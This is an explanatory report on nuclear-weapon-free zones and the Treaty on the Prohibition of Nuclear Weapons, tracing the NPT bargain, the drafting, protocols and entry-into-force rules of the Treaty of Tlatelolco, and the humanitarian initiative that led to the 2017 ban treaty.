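# Nuclear-weapon-free zones and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons

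## What the zones and the prohibition treaty are

A nuclear-weapon-free zone is a region whose states have agreed by treaty to have no nuclear weapons on their territory and to let inspectors check. There are five such zones, the oldest in Latin America, where the treaty opened for signature in 1967. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), adopted in 2017, is open to states in any region and bans the weapons for all that join. Governments without nuclear weapons led the push for both kinds of treaty. Nine states have the weapons or are believed to have them: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. None of them has joined the TPNW, but some have signed protocols to the regional treaties, which are attached agreements in which outside powers promise to respect a zone.

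### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Most of the argument over these treaties is about an older one, the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. *Conferencia de Examen de las Naciones Unidas del Tratado de No Proliferación* (Albert, 2026) describes its terms as a bargain. Five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1 January 1967 could keep their arsenals, and the other parties renounced nuclear weapons in return for access to peaceful nuclear energy under safeguards. Safeguards are the inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to bombs. Every party also undertook to negotiate disarmament.

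Because of the cut-off date, only the United States, Russia (then the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China, which first tested in 1964, can count as "nuclear-weapon states" under the treaty. "Nuclear-armed states" is the usual term for all nine countries with nuclear weapons. It also covers India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the treaty, and North Korea, which joined and later announced that it was leaving.

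The non-proliferation half of the bargain is easier to check than the disarmament half. Inspectors can weigh uranium in a state that has renounced nuclear weapons, but the disarmament pledge has no deadline, warhead target or inspectors. El Heraldo de Saltillo's *Arsenal nuclear mundial podría crecer por primera vez* (2026) reported that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, nonetheless insisted at a meeting in September 2026 that disarmament is a binding legal obligation and not a favour. At the same meeting, the president of the General Assembly, Khalilur Rahman, put the world's stock at a little over 12,000 warheads at the start of 2026, down from a peak of about 70,000 in 1986.

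That is a very large cut, and the nuclear powers can fairly point to it. But the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic arsenals, New START, expired on 5 February 2026, and Rahman said that no binding limits remained for the first time since 1972. The trend may also have turned. NTN24's *Informe Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor advierte aumento de armas nucleares* (2026) gives 9,745 warheads available for use in 2025, 141 more than the year before. (The figure is lower than Rahman's because his total takes in retired warheads that are waiting for dismantlement.)

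Every five years or so, the NPT's parties meet to review the bargain. In May 2026 they failed to agree on a final document for the third time in a row, after 2015 and 2022 (Rauf, *The Bomb Wins Again*, 2026). In a reaction aimed at the five nuclear powers, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's senior disarmament official, called it "simply wrong" to assume that other states will keep their side of the bargain if those powers neglect theirs (Global Issues, *Review of landmark nuclear treaty breaks up without consensus*, 2026).

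Another complaint was that a state that gives up the bomb under the NPT gets no promise in return that nobody will use one against it. Diplomats call such a promise a negative security assurance. The nuclear powers have mostly given these assurances in national statements, which are easier to withdraw than a treaty. France says that since 1982 it has given assurances to more than 100 states, provided they comply with their non-proliferation duties, and that the assurances do not limit its right of self-defence. China describes its own promise as unconditional and complains that most such assurances come with conditions. Both positions appear in the UN Secretary-General's *Comprehensive study of the question of nuclear-weapon-free zones in all its aspects* (2025), a compilation of governments' views. Nakamitsu (2026) says in *Opening Remarks at Side Event* that states without the weapons are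 placing more emphasis on these assurances, and that zone members want the nuclear powers to ratify the protocols faster and discuss their reservations to them.

The NPT stops a state from acquiring nuclear weapons, but it has no clause against hosting an ally's, a practice called stationing. The United States keeps nuclear bombs in several European countries and argues that the treaty allows this because it alone controls them. A region that wants no nuclear weapons on its soil, whoever owns them, needs another treaty.

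The idea of regional zones predates the NPT, so the zones are not simply a reaction to that treaty's failings. Brazil's foreign minister proposed a Latin American zone in 1962, and the region's treaty opened for signature a year before the NPT did. The NPT's drafters accommodated the idea in article VII, which preserves the right of any group of states to conclude regional treaties that assure the total absence of nuclear weapons from their territories.

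### What counts as a zone

The General Assembly defined a nuclear-weapon-free zone in 1975, in resolution 3472 (XXX) B, and the United Nations still uses that definition. A group of states must set up the zone by treaty, "in the free exercises of their sovereignty", and the General Assembly must recognise it. The treaty must define a "statute of total absence of nuclear weapons", including how to draw the zone's boundaries, and establish an international system of verification and control.

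Since 1999, Austria's constitutional law has forbidden anyone to make, store, transport, test or use nuclear weapons in the country. Austria considers that it meets the main legal requirements of a zone in practice, but it has chosen not to seek international recognition, so it is not a zone in the UN's sense.

The definition does not specify who should start a zone or what obligations outside states have toward it. The UN Disarmament Commission's *Report of the Disarmament Commission* (1999) covers much of this in guidelines that governments adopted by consensus. The guidelines, described in the text as a non-exhaustive list of generally accepted observations, are not legally binding, but governments still cite them in arguments.

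Under the guidelines, the initiative for a zone should come "exclusively from States within the region concerned", all the states of the region should pursue it, and a proposal should go forward only once they agree on the aim. These conditions protect a region from a great power that might impose a zone to disarm its rival's neighbours, but they also let one unwilling state hold up a zone. The General Assembly took up a Middle East zone in 1974, and a UN conference on it had held five sessions by 2025, but there is still no treaty. Israel has never joined the NPT.

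Inside the zone, members may not develop, manufacture, control, possess, test, station or transport any nuclear explosive device "for any purpose", wording that also rules out so-called peaceful explosions. They also may not let another state station such devices there, a practice the NPT does not prohibit. IAEA safeguards cover all their nuclear activities, and civil nuclear power stays legal.

Nuclear-weapon states take part through the protocols. Zone members should consult them during drafting, and a nuclear-weapon state that signs and ratifies a protocol is legally bound to respect the zone and not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against its members. Because the protocols are separate agreements, an outside state can accept these duties without joining the zone.

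One provision of the guidelines is hard to reconcile with "total absence". It lets each member decide whether to admit foreign ships and aircraft to its ports and airfields, and it preserves ships' rights of passage under the law of the sea. A submarine carrying nuclear missiles can therefore cross a zone lawfully, so a "nuclear-weapon-free" zone excludes weapons based there but not necessarily weapons in transit. The naval powers would probably not have accepted guidelines without this provision.

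### The five treaties, and some places without people

| Treaty | Area | Opened for signature | In force | Parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tlatelolco | Latin America and the Caribbean | 1967 | 1969 | 33 |
| Rarotonga | South Pacific | 1985 | 1986 | 13 |
| Bangkok | Southeast Asia | 1995 | 1997 | 10 |
| Pelindaba | Africa | 1996 | 2009 | more than 40 |
| Central Asia | Central Asia | 2006 | 2009 | 5 |

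The Latin American number is the firmest. OPANAL (2026), the agency that oversees the Treaty of Tlatelolco, counts 33 member states, the whole region. The African number causes most of the disagreement between published lists. Some give 53, which is roughly how many states lie in the zone, but a state becomes a party only by ratifying, and some African governments have not. Older totals also count states that haven't ratified. The Disarmament Commission's figure of 107 states in 1999 included states that had only signed a zone treaty along with those that had joined one.

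Mongolia, which lies between Russia and China, has its own nuclear-weapon-free status, which the General Assembly welcomed in 1998. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 demilitarised Antarctica, which keeps out nuclear weapons. The Seabed Treaty, in force since 1972, bars states from placing nuclear weapons on the ocean floor beyond a coastal strip, but it does not restrict submarines. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids putting nuclear weapons in orbit but allows missiles to pass through space on the way to a target.

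The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom all joined the treaties on Antarctica, the seabed and outer space. This was probably easier because they had no weapons stationed and no allies to defend in those places. Establishing zones in populated regions has been harder. Including Antarctica, the zones already covered more than half of the Earth's land in 1999, before Central Asia was added, but only about two in five people live in one.

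### The UN's second look

The UN has studied the zones comprehensively only once, in 1975. Nakamitsu says that one zone existed then, while Egypt counts two because it includes Antarctica. OPANAL points out that the 1975 study and the 1999 guidelines are still the only guides for a region that wants to create its own zone.

In December 2024 the UN General Assembly ordered a new study through *Comprehensive study of the question of nuclear-weapon-free zones in all its aspects* (2024), its resolution 79/241, which provides for a group of up to 25 experts to assess existing and potential zones and recommend ways to strengthen them. The UN's financial problems reduced the group to 15, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. China, France, Russia and the United Kingdom have experts in the group, and the United States is the only nuclear-weapon state that does not.

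Governments want different things from the study. France wants it to compare how the zones monitor and verify compliance. China wants the experts to consider whether a zone member's military alliance with a nuclear power undermines the zone, and links this question to American alliances and Australia's planned nuclear-powered submarines. India doubts that the study will add anything. The group's last session was due in July 2026, and the General Assembly asked to receive the study at the session that opened that September. No published report or recommendations could be found by 4 December 2026, but the study is not yet late because the Assembly's session runs into September 2027.

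### Who belongs to the prohibition treaty

Governments adopted the prohibition treaty on 7 July 2017, and it entered into force on 22 January 2021. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor (2026), a yearly report by Norwegian People's Aid and the Federation of American Scientists, calls it the only legally binding global treaty that outlaws nuclear weapons. UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026) lists development, testing, possession and the threat of use among the activities the treaty prohibits. The treaty has no protocol for nuclear-armed states to sign, so they can take part only by joining the treaty itself and giving up their weapons.

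The treaty had 75 parties and 26 further signatories when its first review conference met in New York in the week to 4 December 2026. WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, an Associated Press report, adds that 46 other countries attended as observers and that all nine nuclear-armed states stayed away. Parties and signatories together make up just over half of the UN's 193 members, and parties alone about two-fifths. Growth has slowed, with the combined total rising only from 99 at the end of 2025 to 101 a year later.

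NTN24 reports that the Monitor counts 47 countries that actively oppose the treaty, three-quarters of them in Europe. The Monitor also lists 33 umbrella states, which have no nuclear weapons but rely on an ally's for their defence.

### Four things "constrain" can mean

Do these treaties constrain the nuclear powers? People who answer yes and people who answer no are often talking about different things.

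A treaty can bind its own members. This is the least disputed meaning and also the easiest to overrate, because nearly every member of a zone or of the prohibition treaty had already renounced nuclear weapons under the NPT. The treaties matter for what they add to that commitment, such as a ban on hosting another country's weapons or a regional agency that keeps neighbours talking when one has doubts about another's reactors.

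A zone treaty can also bind an outside power that signs a protocol. The protocol sets out the legal constraint, but it has to be read together with the interpretative declarations that the powers have attached to their signatures, which state how they understand the duty they are accepting. Argentina argues that some of the declarations on the Latin American protocols amount to reservations, which the treaty does not allow, and wants them withdrawn.

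The claim that a treaty changes the conduct of a power that signs nothing is much stronger, and it needs evidence about causes. Melissa Parke, who heads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, offered an example at the December 2026 conference. The United Kingdom had just opened an inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests, and France had just widened its compensation law for victims of its own tests. Parke said both governments knew that this was a key issue for the meeting. The meeting may have influenced them, but test veterans had been pressing both governments for decades, and neither step affects either country's nuclear arsenal.

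Finally, a treaty may influence a nuclear power indirectly, through the ally that hosts its bombs, the company that builds its missiles, the bank that lends to that company, or its own voters. The power could then find its policy harder or more expensive to carry out, even if it never accepts that the treaty has any force. This kind of success would appear first in the decisions of parliaments and company boards, and only later, if at all, in the arsenals.

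There are three competing views of what the treaties achieve, and they rely on different meanings of "achieve". In the first view, developed mostly by Latin American governments, regional zones work because they keep nuclear weapons out of an actual place and secure binding promises from the nuclear powers. Supporters of the prohibition treaty believe that states without the weapons should outlaw them without waiting for anyone's permission, because the stigma will in time make having them less attractive, even for states that never join. The nuclear powers and most of their allies reply that a ban without the states that have the weapons removes none of them, ignores the threats that deterrence is meant to address, and may damage the NPT.

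## The case for regional zones, as Latin America made it

In the preamble to the United Nations' *Treaty for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in Latin America* (1967), the governments that made the first zone described their territories as entirely free of nuclear weapons and called it their duty to keep them that way. They argued that a weapon in any one country would make that country a target, pull the whole region into an arms race, and use up money they wanted for development.

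This reasoning does not depend on what the nuclear powers do with their arsenals. Latin American states could act on it by making promises to one another. They could then ask the nuclear powers to respect the zone and not use nuclear weapons against its members, a much smaller request than disarmament. A power that kept no warheads in Latin America and had no plan to attack it would lose very little by agreeing. A zone would be worth having even without general disarmament, although the preamble calls zones a means to that goal and not an end in themselves.

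Alfonso García Robles, a Mexican diplomat who chaired the negotiations throughout and received the Nobel Peace Prize in 1982, did the most to turn this argument into law. The zone might not exist without the clause on when the treaty would start to apply, and his Nobel lecture, *The Latin American Nuclear-Weapon Free Zone* (1982), gave more space to that clause than to any of the treaty's prohibitions.

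### From the missile crisis to a treaty

Brazil's foreign minister, Afonso Arinos de Melo Franco, proposed a nuclear-weapon-free zone for Latin America in September 1962. The proposal became urgent the next month, when the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba. The two powers came close to nuclear war in the Caribbean, and the region's governments had almost no say in how the crisis ended.

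Mexico had a further reason for alarm. According to Rodriguez, in *Mexican Leadership in Addressing Nuclear Risks, 1962-1968*, Soviet strategy targeted Mexican cities, both on the border and inland, to stop help from reaching the United States in a nuclear war, so staying neutral would not have protected them. Rodriguez also thinks the timing helped, because the crisis had given the superpowers and everyone else a common interest in limits.

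On 29 April 1963 the presidents of Bolivia, Brazil, Chile, Ecuador and Mexico declared that they were ready to sign a regional agreement not to make, store or test nuclear weapons "or devices for launching nuclear weapons". The drafters later dropped the part about launching devices. Eleven Latin American states took the idea to the UN General Assembly, which welcomed it that November. Mexico held consultations over the following year, and in November 1964 a conference in Mexico City set up a preparatory commission to write the treaty. The commission had 21 member states, and García Robles chaired it.

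Although Soviet missiles in Cuba had prompted the treaty, Cuba refused to take part in the negotiations because it objected to the American base at Guantánamo, American bases elsewhere in the region and US policy towards it. The Soviet Union sympathised with Cuba and sent no observers. The United States, the United Kingdom and France did send observers to the final session, according to its official record, the Final Act, which Mexico's ambassador to the UN forwarded to the Secretary-General (Cuevas Cancino (1967), in *Lettre datée du 20 février 1967, adressée au Secrétaire général*).

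The commission first met in March 1965 and finished its work in less than two years. It started with the articles on inspection and control, which it completed by September 1965, before any others. García Robles points out that disarmament negotiators generally do the reverse. Such talks often stall over inspection, so settling it early probably saved a good deal of time, although it must also have helped that no member had nuclear weapons to hide.

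By November 1966 few disputes remained, mainly over the area the treaty would cover and when it would take effect. The commission approved the text unanimously on 12 February 1967. Two days later, fourteen of the 21 members signed it in Tlatelolco, the district of Mexico City that houses the foreign ministry and gave the treaty its usual name.

A regional treaty keeps outside powers from dictating its terms, but it also lets neighbours exclude one another. Article 25 of the Treaty of Tlatelolco blocked the admission of any territory already in dispute between a Latin American state and a country outside the continent. This kept out Guyana, much of which Venezuela claimed, and later Belize, which Guatemala claimed. The parties amended the article in May 1991, as the official Dutch treaty series, Tractatenblad, records. Belize signed in 1992 and Guyana in 1995.

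### What members may not do

Article 1 commits each party to use its nuclear material and facilities only for peaceful purposes. Under the English text reproduced by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, each party must also prohibit and prevent the testing, use, manufacture or acquisition of nuclear weapons by any means on its territory, including its airspace and territorial sea. The same ban covers the "receipt, storage, installation, deployment and any form of possession" of nuclear weapons, whether the party acts for itself or for someone else. A second paragraph, which is not limited to the parties' own territory, forbids them to take part in, encourage or authorise such activities.

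Article 1 of the Treaty of Tlatelolco bans the "receipt" and "installation" of nuclear weapons because of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis. Cuba never controlled the Soviet warheads, so a ban on owning nuclear weapons would not have covered it. Under article 1, a host state breaks the treaty by letting the weapons in, even if another state controls them.

Article 5 defines a nuclear weapon as a device that can release nuclear energy in an uncontrolled way and has features suited to use in war. A missile or aircraft that carries the device is not included if it can be separated from the device. Earlier drafts included delivery vehicles, in line with the presidents' declaration, but the commission dropped them in 1966 as a technical improvement. Leaving them out also made the treaty easier to accept, since most air forces have aircraft that could carry a bomb.

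The second half of the definition caused trouble because of article 18, which allows nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes. In the 1960s engineers in several countries seriously considered digging canals and harbours with nuclear charges. In the Final Act that Cuevas Cancino forwarded, Nicaragua reserved the right to use nuclear energy to move large quantities of earth, such as for canals between the oceans. Brazil told the disarmament talks in Geneva in May 1967 that it would not give up the right to make or receive nuclear explosives for large engineering works.

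Under Article 18, a state planning such an explosion must tell OPANAL and the IAEA in advance what the device is and where it came from, the place and purpose of the explosion, its expected force and any likely fallout. Both agencies may send staff to watch the preparations and inspect the device. But the United Nations' *Study on all the aspects of regional disarmament* (1980) notes that the article expressly covers devices similar to those in weapons. Nobody has built a nuclear explosive that could be used for peaceful work, such as digging a harbour, but not as a weapon.

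García Robles answered this in October 1967, when he told a UN committee that article 18 permits an explosion only if it can take place without breaking articles 1 and 5, which means using a device that does not meet the definition of a weapon. No such device existed, so on his reading the article permitted no explosions until someone invented one. The United States read the article in a similar way, but Brazil and Argentina did not. In June 1968 García Robles reported that both countries would withhold support from the NPT while it banned peaceful explosions.

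His reading is safer and probably better, since the drafters made article 18 subject to the other articles. Still, a ban should be clear enough that its chief negotiator doesn't have to explain that an exception permits nothing. Governments had abandoned the distinction by the time of the UN's 1999 guidelines.

### Inspection and the agency

The treaty relies on two bodies. One is the IAEA, which already had inspectors and methods. It does the technical work, and every party must conclude a safeguards agreement with it. Mexico signed its agreement in September 1968, before the NPT was in force. García Robles told the UN in 1966 that using the IAEA to check compliance with a treaty of this kind was an innovation.

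The second body is the region's own agency, OPANAL, based in Mexico City. All the parties sit in its General Conference, which normally meets every two years, and a smaller Council and a Secretariat handle business in between. Each party reports to the agency every six months, and the agency can ask for a special report when something needs explaining.

Special inspections, under article 16, are the strongest tool in the original text. A party that suspects another of a forbidden activity can state its reasons and ask the Council for an inspection, and an accused party can request one to clear its name. Special inspections can be used to look for what a state has not declared, whereas routine safeguards account for declared material.

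If OPANAL's General Conference finds a serious violation, its main recourse is to report the case to the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. That can embarrass a member in front of its neighbours, but any stronger punishment is up to the Security Council, where five nuclear powers hold vetoes.

Brazil values OPANAL less for detecting violations than for giving neighbours a place to talk. In its 2025 contribution to the study of zones ordered by the UN General Assembly, Brazil describes the agency as a permanent channel for communication and negotiation that has helped to dispel uncertainty. This is a fair account of what a small secretariat can do, provided the neighbours are members.

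### What the powers signed

Some outside countries governed territory inside the zone. The Netherlands, which had colonies in the Caribbean and South America, asked shortly before the commission's last session to take part with full rights. It then let the request drop. The commission decided that states from outside the continent should not be parties to the treaty, and those that governed territory in the zone got a separate agreement, Protocol I.

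A state that ratifies Protocol I applies the treaty's prohibitions, definitions and safeguards duty to its territories in the region. For the United States these are mainly Puerto Rico and the Virgin Islands, and for France they are French Guiana and its Caribbean islands. States that ratify the protocol have no seat or vote in OPANAL, and in exchange they do not have to submit the six-monthly reports or accept the special inspections. García Robles defended this as a balance between fewer rights and fewer obligations.

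Protocol II is for the nuclear-weapon states, and it contains the limited promise at the centre of the Latin American case. A power that ratifies it accepts three duties:

1. to respect the zone's nuclear-free status "in all its express aims and provisions";
2. to do nothing that contributes to a violation of article 1 in the territories where the treaty applies;
3. not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against the treaty's parties.

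The ratification dates show how quickly each power came round.

| State | Protocol I ratified | Protocol II ratified |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 11 December 1969 | 11 December 1969 |
| Netherlands | 26 July 1971 | does not apply |
| United States | 23 November 1981 | 12 May 1971 |
| France | 24 August 1992 | 22 March 1974 |
| China | does not apply | 12 June 1974 |
| Soviet Union | does not apply | 8 January 1979 |

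It took twelve years for all five powers to make the promise, which is a long time if it required so little of them. Much of the delay came from political disputes unrelated to nuclear strategy. The Soviet Union held back in support of Cuba. China at first refused to deal with the commission because it was excluded from the UN and was in a dispute with the United States, but it ratified within three years of taking its UN seat. These objections were to the other governments involved, and they faded when the politics changed.

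Protocol I took 25 years. It requires a power to give up basing rights on land that it governs, which is a bigger concession than Protocol II's requirement not to attack countries it probably had no wish to attack. In December 1982 García Robles believed that French ratification was "well advanced", but France took almost ten more years to ratify.

Protocol II, unlike Protocol I, carries over the treaty's ban on reservations, which may be one reason the powers called their attached statements "declarations". Even with those declarations, Protocol II is unusual because it is still the only protocol of its kind that all five nuclear-weapon states have ratified, as China points out in its contribution to the same study.

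In May 1968 García Robles told the UN that his treaty was "superior" to the draft NPT. According to Rodriguez's summary, he argued that it put more constraints on the nuclear powers, defined a nuclear weapon more precisely and had a more developed system of control. The point about constraints is the strongest, since the NPT has no counterpart to Protocol II. The more precise definition had a drawback, because it caused an argument over peaceful explosions.

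He was also willing to use one treaty as leverage for the other. In June 1968 he advised his government not to sign the NPT that year unless the Soviet Union signed Protocol II. The Soviet Union signed the protocol in 1978.

### When the treaty took effect, and for whom

By April 1966 the commission had split over when the treaty should start to apply. One group wanted the normal rule, under which a treaty binds the states that have ratified it as they ratify. OPANAL would open once eleven states had done so, because eleven was a majority of the 21. The other group, which included Brazil, wanted nothing to take effect for anyone until four conditions held:

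1. every state in the region had ratified the treaty;
2. every outside state with territory there had ratified Protocol I;
3. every nuclear-weapon state had ratified Protocol II;
4. every party had a safeguards agreement with the IAEA.

Both positions make sense. A country that renounces nuclear weapons while its rival keeps the option open takes a risk, and it gets nothing in return if the nuclear powers never promise to leave it alone. But a rule that requires every state's consent lets any one of them block the treaty, and the states whose consent was needed included Cuba, China and the Soviet Union, none of which was attending the negotiations.

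In December 1966 the commission's coordinating committee found a way to adopt both. Article 28 begins with the four conditions as the general rule. Its second paragraph gives every signatory an "imprescriptible right to waive, wholly or in part" those conditions, by attaching a declaration to its ratification or adding one later. For a state that waives all of them, the treaty is in force from the day it deposits the declaration. Once the treaty is in force this way for eleven states, Mexico, as keeper of the treaty, must call a meeting to set up OPANAL.

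Mexico ratified the treaty on 20 September 1967 and waived all the conditions for its entry into force. Strictly speaking, the treaty was then in force for Mexico, but Mexico was the only party and so had no obligations to any other state. El Salvador ratified on 22 April 1968, also with a full waiver, and the treaty then bound the two countries to each other. The UN's treaty series gives that date as the treaty's entry into force.

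Brazil ratified the treaty on 29 January 1968, ahead of El Salvador, but did not waive the four conditions for its entry into force. None of the conditions had been met, so Brazil was not bound by the treaty. It also lacked the protection of Protocol II, which covers only states for which the treaty is in force. Argentina, which had signed but not ratified, was in the same position during the Falklands war of 1982. Brazil waived the conditions in May 1994.

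Other ratifications with waivers followed, and Barbados became the eleventh on 25 April 1969. That triggered the clause on OPANAL, and the agency's General Conference opened in Mexico City on 2 September. Governments that date the treaty to 1969, including Argentina and Brazil, count from when it had an institution and as many parties as a majority of the original negotiators. The 1968 date used in other sources marks when the treaty took effect for the first two states. Neither date is wrong, but for any particular country the date that matters is when the treaty took effect there.

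Under the general rule alone, the treaty could not have bound any state until Cuba, the last state in the region, ratified it on 23 October 2002, more than 35 years after the treaty opened for signature. The Soviet Union had completed the set of Protocol II ratifications in 1979, and France had completed those for Protocol I in 1992. With the waiver, the treaty was in force for 22 states by 1980.

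García Robles concluded from this that a zone can begin without every state in its region, and he called the contrary assumption a myth. He argued that a state can neither force others to join nor stop them from going ahead. Brazil, which made so little use of the waiver for 26 years, now recommends it to regions considering their own zones. Its contribution to the UN study praises the fact that states could join at their own pace.

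The waiver let willing states start the zone, but it could not bring in the holdouts, which included Argentina and Brazil, the two countries most able to build a bomb. A zone that starts without the states that matter most relies on their joining later. The treaty also covers only its members' territories until all four conditions are met, after which it extends over a huge area of the Atlantic and Pacific, far beyond anyone's territorial waters.

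### Why the drafters left transit out

One draft listed "transport" among the forbidden acts, but the final text does not. The commission recorded its reasons on 7 February 1967. If the carrier is a party to the treaty, the ban on "any form of possession" already covers the transport. If the carrier is any other state, the transport counts as transit. The treaty has no rule on transit, so ordinary international law applies, and under that law, the commission said, each state may grant or refuse permission case by case.

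Argentina rejected this and declared in the same Final Act that the treaty had to prohibit transport, including transit, because allowing it went against the spirit of a text whose stated purpose was the total denuclearisation of Latin America. On this view, a zone is not fully free of nuclear weapons if a member government can let a nuclear-armed ship into its port.

The commission replied that members had conceded nothing, since any of them could still refuse transit. That is legally true, but the power is weaker in practice because a government can refuse only what it knows about, and the United States would not say which of its ships carried nuclear weapons. Foreign ships also have a right of innocent passage, which lets them cross a country's territorial sea without permission so long as they do not threaten that country. García Robles acknowledged in October 1967 that this right still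 applied. He added that the commission regarded transit over land as forbidden, but it is hard to find anything in the treaty's text that distinguishes it from transit by sea.

There was also a practical reason not to ban transit, though the record leaves it out. American warships constantly used the Caribbean and the Panama Canal. A ban would have required Washington either to reveal what they carried or to send them elsewhere. That would no longer have been a limited promise, and Washington would almost certainly have refused to ratify Protocol II.

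The treaty's preamble justified the zone on the grounds that a nuclear weapon on a country's soil makes it a target and starts an arms race among its neighbours. A missile base does both for as long as it stands. A submarine passing through does neither, or at least not to the same degree. If the goal was the total absence of nuclear weapons, Argentina was right that leaving out transit defeated the treaty's purpose. But the treaty would have made the Cuban deployment of 1962 illegal without restricting the passage of ships.

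## The case for a ban made without the nuclear powers

The Latin American governments asked the nuclear-weapon states only to respect their zone. The governments that wrote the prohibition treaty wanted those states to give up their arsenals but did not expect any of them to sign. They went ahead because they believed the law can forbid a weapon before its owners give it up.

Austria made this case in October 2016 to the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. The Austrian ambassador, Thomas Hajnoczi, argued that no similar treaty had started with every state taking part, so it made no sense to demand that of this one. *UN Approves Start of Nuclear Ban Talks* (Reif, 2016) reprints part of the speech. In the speech, Hajnoczi also accepted that a ban alone would not remove the weapons, but said it would provide a legal basis on which governments could later build a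 system to eliminate them and verify the results.

When the negotiating conference adopted the treaty in July 2017, Austria's delegate cited a precedent, which appears in the United Nations' *Conference to Negotiate Legally Binding Instrument Banning Nuclear Weapons Adopts Treaty*. With chemical and biological weapons, he said, legal prohibition came first and elimination followed. That is true, but it supports only half of the argument. The United States and Russia, which had the largest stocks of chemical weapons, helped to negotiate the 1993 convention that bans them. The precedent shows that prohibition can come before elimination, but not that it works when the owners stay away. (The bans on landmines and cluster munitions are closer models.)

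The argument about consent is stronger. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, the UN's usual forum for such treaties, decides by consensus, and its 65 members include all nine nuclear-armed states. PNND's *UN agrees to nuclear prohibition negotiations* points out that it has negotiated nothing since it finished the nuclear test-ban treaty in 1996. The NPT's review conferences also need consensus. A nuclear power can therefore refuse to be bound by a new treaty and stop other states from negotiating one, unless they do so outside these forums.

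### From one sentence to a negotiating mandate

In May 2010 the NPT's parties unanimously adopted a final document, according to the United Nations' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty Review Adopts Outcome Document at Last Moment* (2010). One sentence, in the text reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2015), expressed "deep concern at the catastrophic humanitarian consequences of any use of nuclear weapons" and reaffirmed that all states must comply at all times with international humanitarian law, the rules that protect civilians and the wounded in war. CNDP's *NPT Analysis of Outcome* (2017) notes that the parties had never used this language together before.

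The sentence was useful because the five nuclear-weapon states had agreed to it. Other governments could now ask how anyone could use a nuclear weapon on or near a city and still obey the law.

Rebecca Johnson, vice-chair of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), a coalition founded in 2007, says in Inter Press Service's *U.N. Nuke Meet Ends with Good Intentions and Empty Promises* (2010) that it was not enough to reaffirm commitments that governments had made 10 or 15 years earlier and failed to honour.

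Norway, Mexico and Austria then hosted conferences on what nuclear explosions do to people, held in Oslo in March 2013, Nayarit in February 2014 and Vienna in December 2014. Doctors, relief agencies and scientists spoke alongside diplomats. Norway's summary of the Oslo meeting concluded that no state or international body could deal adequately with the immediate emergency after even one detonation.

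This approach let governments without nuclear weapons speak with authority. They have little standing in an argument about warhead numbers, but they do know how many burns patients their hospitals can treat. Many governments went on to conclude that having nuclear weapons makes a country's own population less safe. The conferences had good evidence about the damage from an explosion, but medical evidence can't settle whether deterrence makes an explosion less likely.

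At the end of the Vienna conference, Austria issued a pledge in its own name to work to fill the "legal gap" on nuclear weapons. Other governments endorsed it, and it became known as the humanitarian pledge. The United Nations' *Report of the Open-ended Working Group taking forward multilateral nuclear disarmament negotiations* (2016) summarises their commitment as the "stigmatization, prohibition and elimination" of nuclear weapons. The strategy was, more or less, to stigmatise the weapons first, then prohibit them, and then eliminate them.

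Global treaties ban biological and chemical weapons outright, while the NPT bans nuclear weapons only for the states that have renounced them. More than 120 governments signed a paper calling this difference a gap, for the working group that the General Assembly had set up to discuss legal measures. Others denied that there was a gap, pointing to the NPT's disarmament pledge.

The group met in Geneva in 2016, and none of the nine nuclear-armed states attended. It compared four ways forward:

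- a comprehensive convention, which would ban the weapons and set a timetable for destroying them;
- a short treaty containing only the ban;
- a framework agreement, to which governments would add detailed protocols over time;
- a "progressive approach", favoured by 24 states, most of them American allies, which would leave any final convention until arsenals were already very small.

Many non-aligned governments had long preferred the comprehensive convention, but it could not work without the nuclear-armed states, which would have to destroy their warheads. The United Nations' *Chair's Synthesis Paper* (2016) reports that supporters of the short treaty thought it could be effective even if no nuclear-armed state joined at the start. That made it the only option its supporters could carry out by themselves. It was also the treaty option that would do the least about existing weapons, and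 the working group's report called it an "interim or partial step".

The group's draft report said only that some states recommended negotiations. After someone asked for a vote, the group voted 62 to 27, with 8 abstentions, to change the wording so that the group itself recommended them. Once consensus had gone, the majority probably had little reason to keep the softer wording. Through later votes, states turned the Geneva plan into a treaty.

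| Date | Decision | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 August 2016 | Working group adopts its report | 68 | 22 | 13 |
| 27 October 2016 | First Committee approves negotiations | 123 | 38 | 16 |
| 23 December 2016 | General Assembly confirms the mandate | 113 | 35 | 13 |
| 7 July 2017 | Conference adopts the treaty | 122 | 1 | 1 |

Ray Acheson of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom called the October vote a revolt of the vast majority of states, in Reaching Critical Will's *United Nations adopts resolution to prohibit nuclear weapons in 2017* (2016). Among the nuclear-armed states, the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and Israel voted against, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. North Korea voted in favour seven weeks after testing a bomb, so a yes vote did not always signal sincere support for a ban.

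A separate resolution that autumn on the humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons won 143 votes in the same committee, according to the United Nations. Some 20 governments were therefore willing to deplore the weapons' effects but not to start negotiating a ban.

*Taking forward multilateral nuclear disarmament negotiations* (2017), the UN General Assembly's mandate for the conference, applied the Assembly's rules of procedure unless the conference agreed otherwise. Those rules let two-thirds of the states present and voting adopt a treaty, so no single state could block it. Choosing them was probably the sponsors' most important decision.

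The conference had about four weeks to negotiate, in March and then in June and July 2017. Elayne Whyte Gómez of Costa Rica presided. The Netherlands, the only NATO member to take part, objected to the text, asked for a recorded vote and cast the single vote against, while Singapore abstained.

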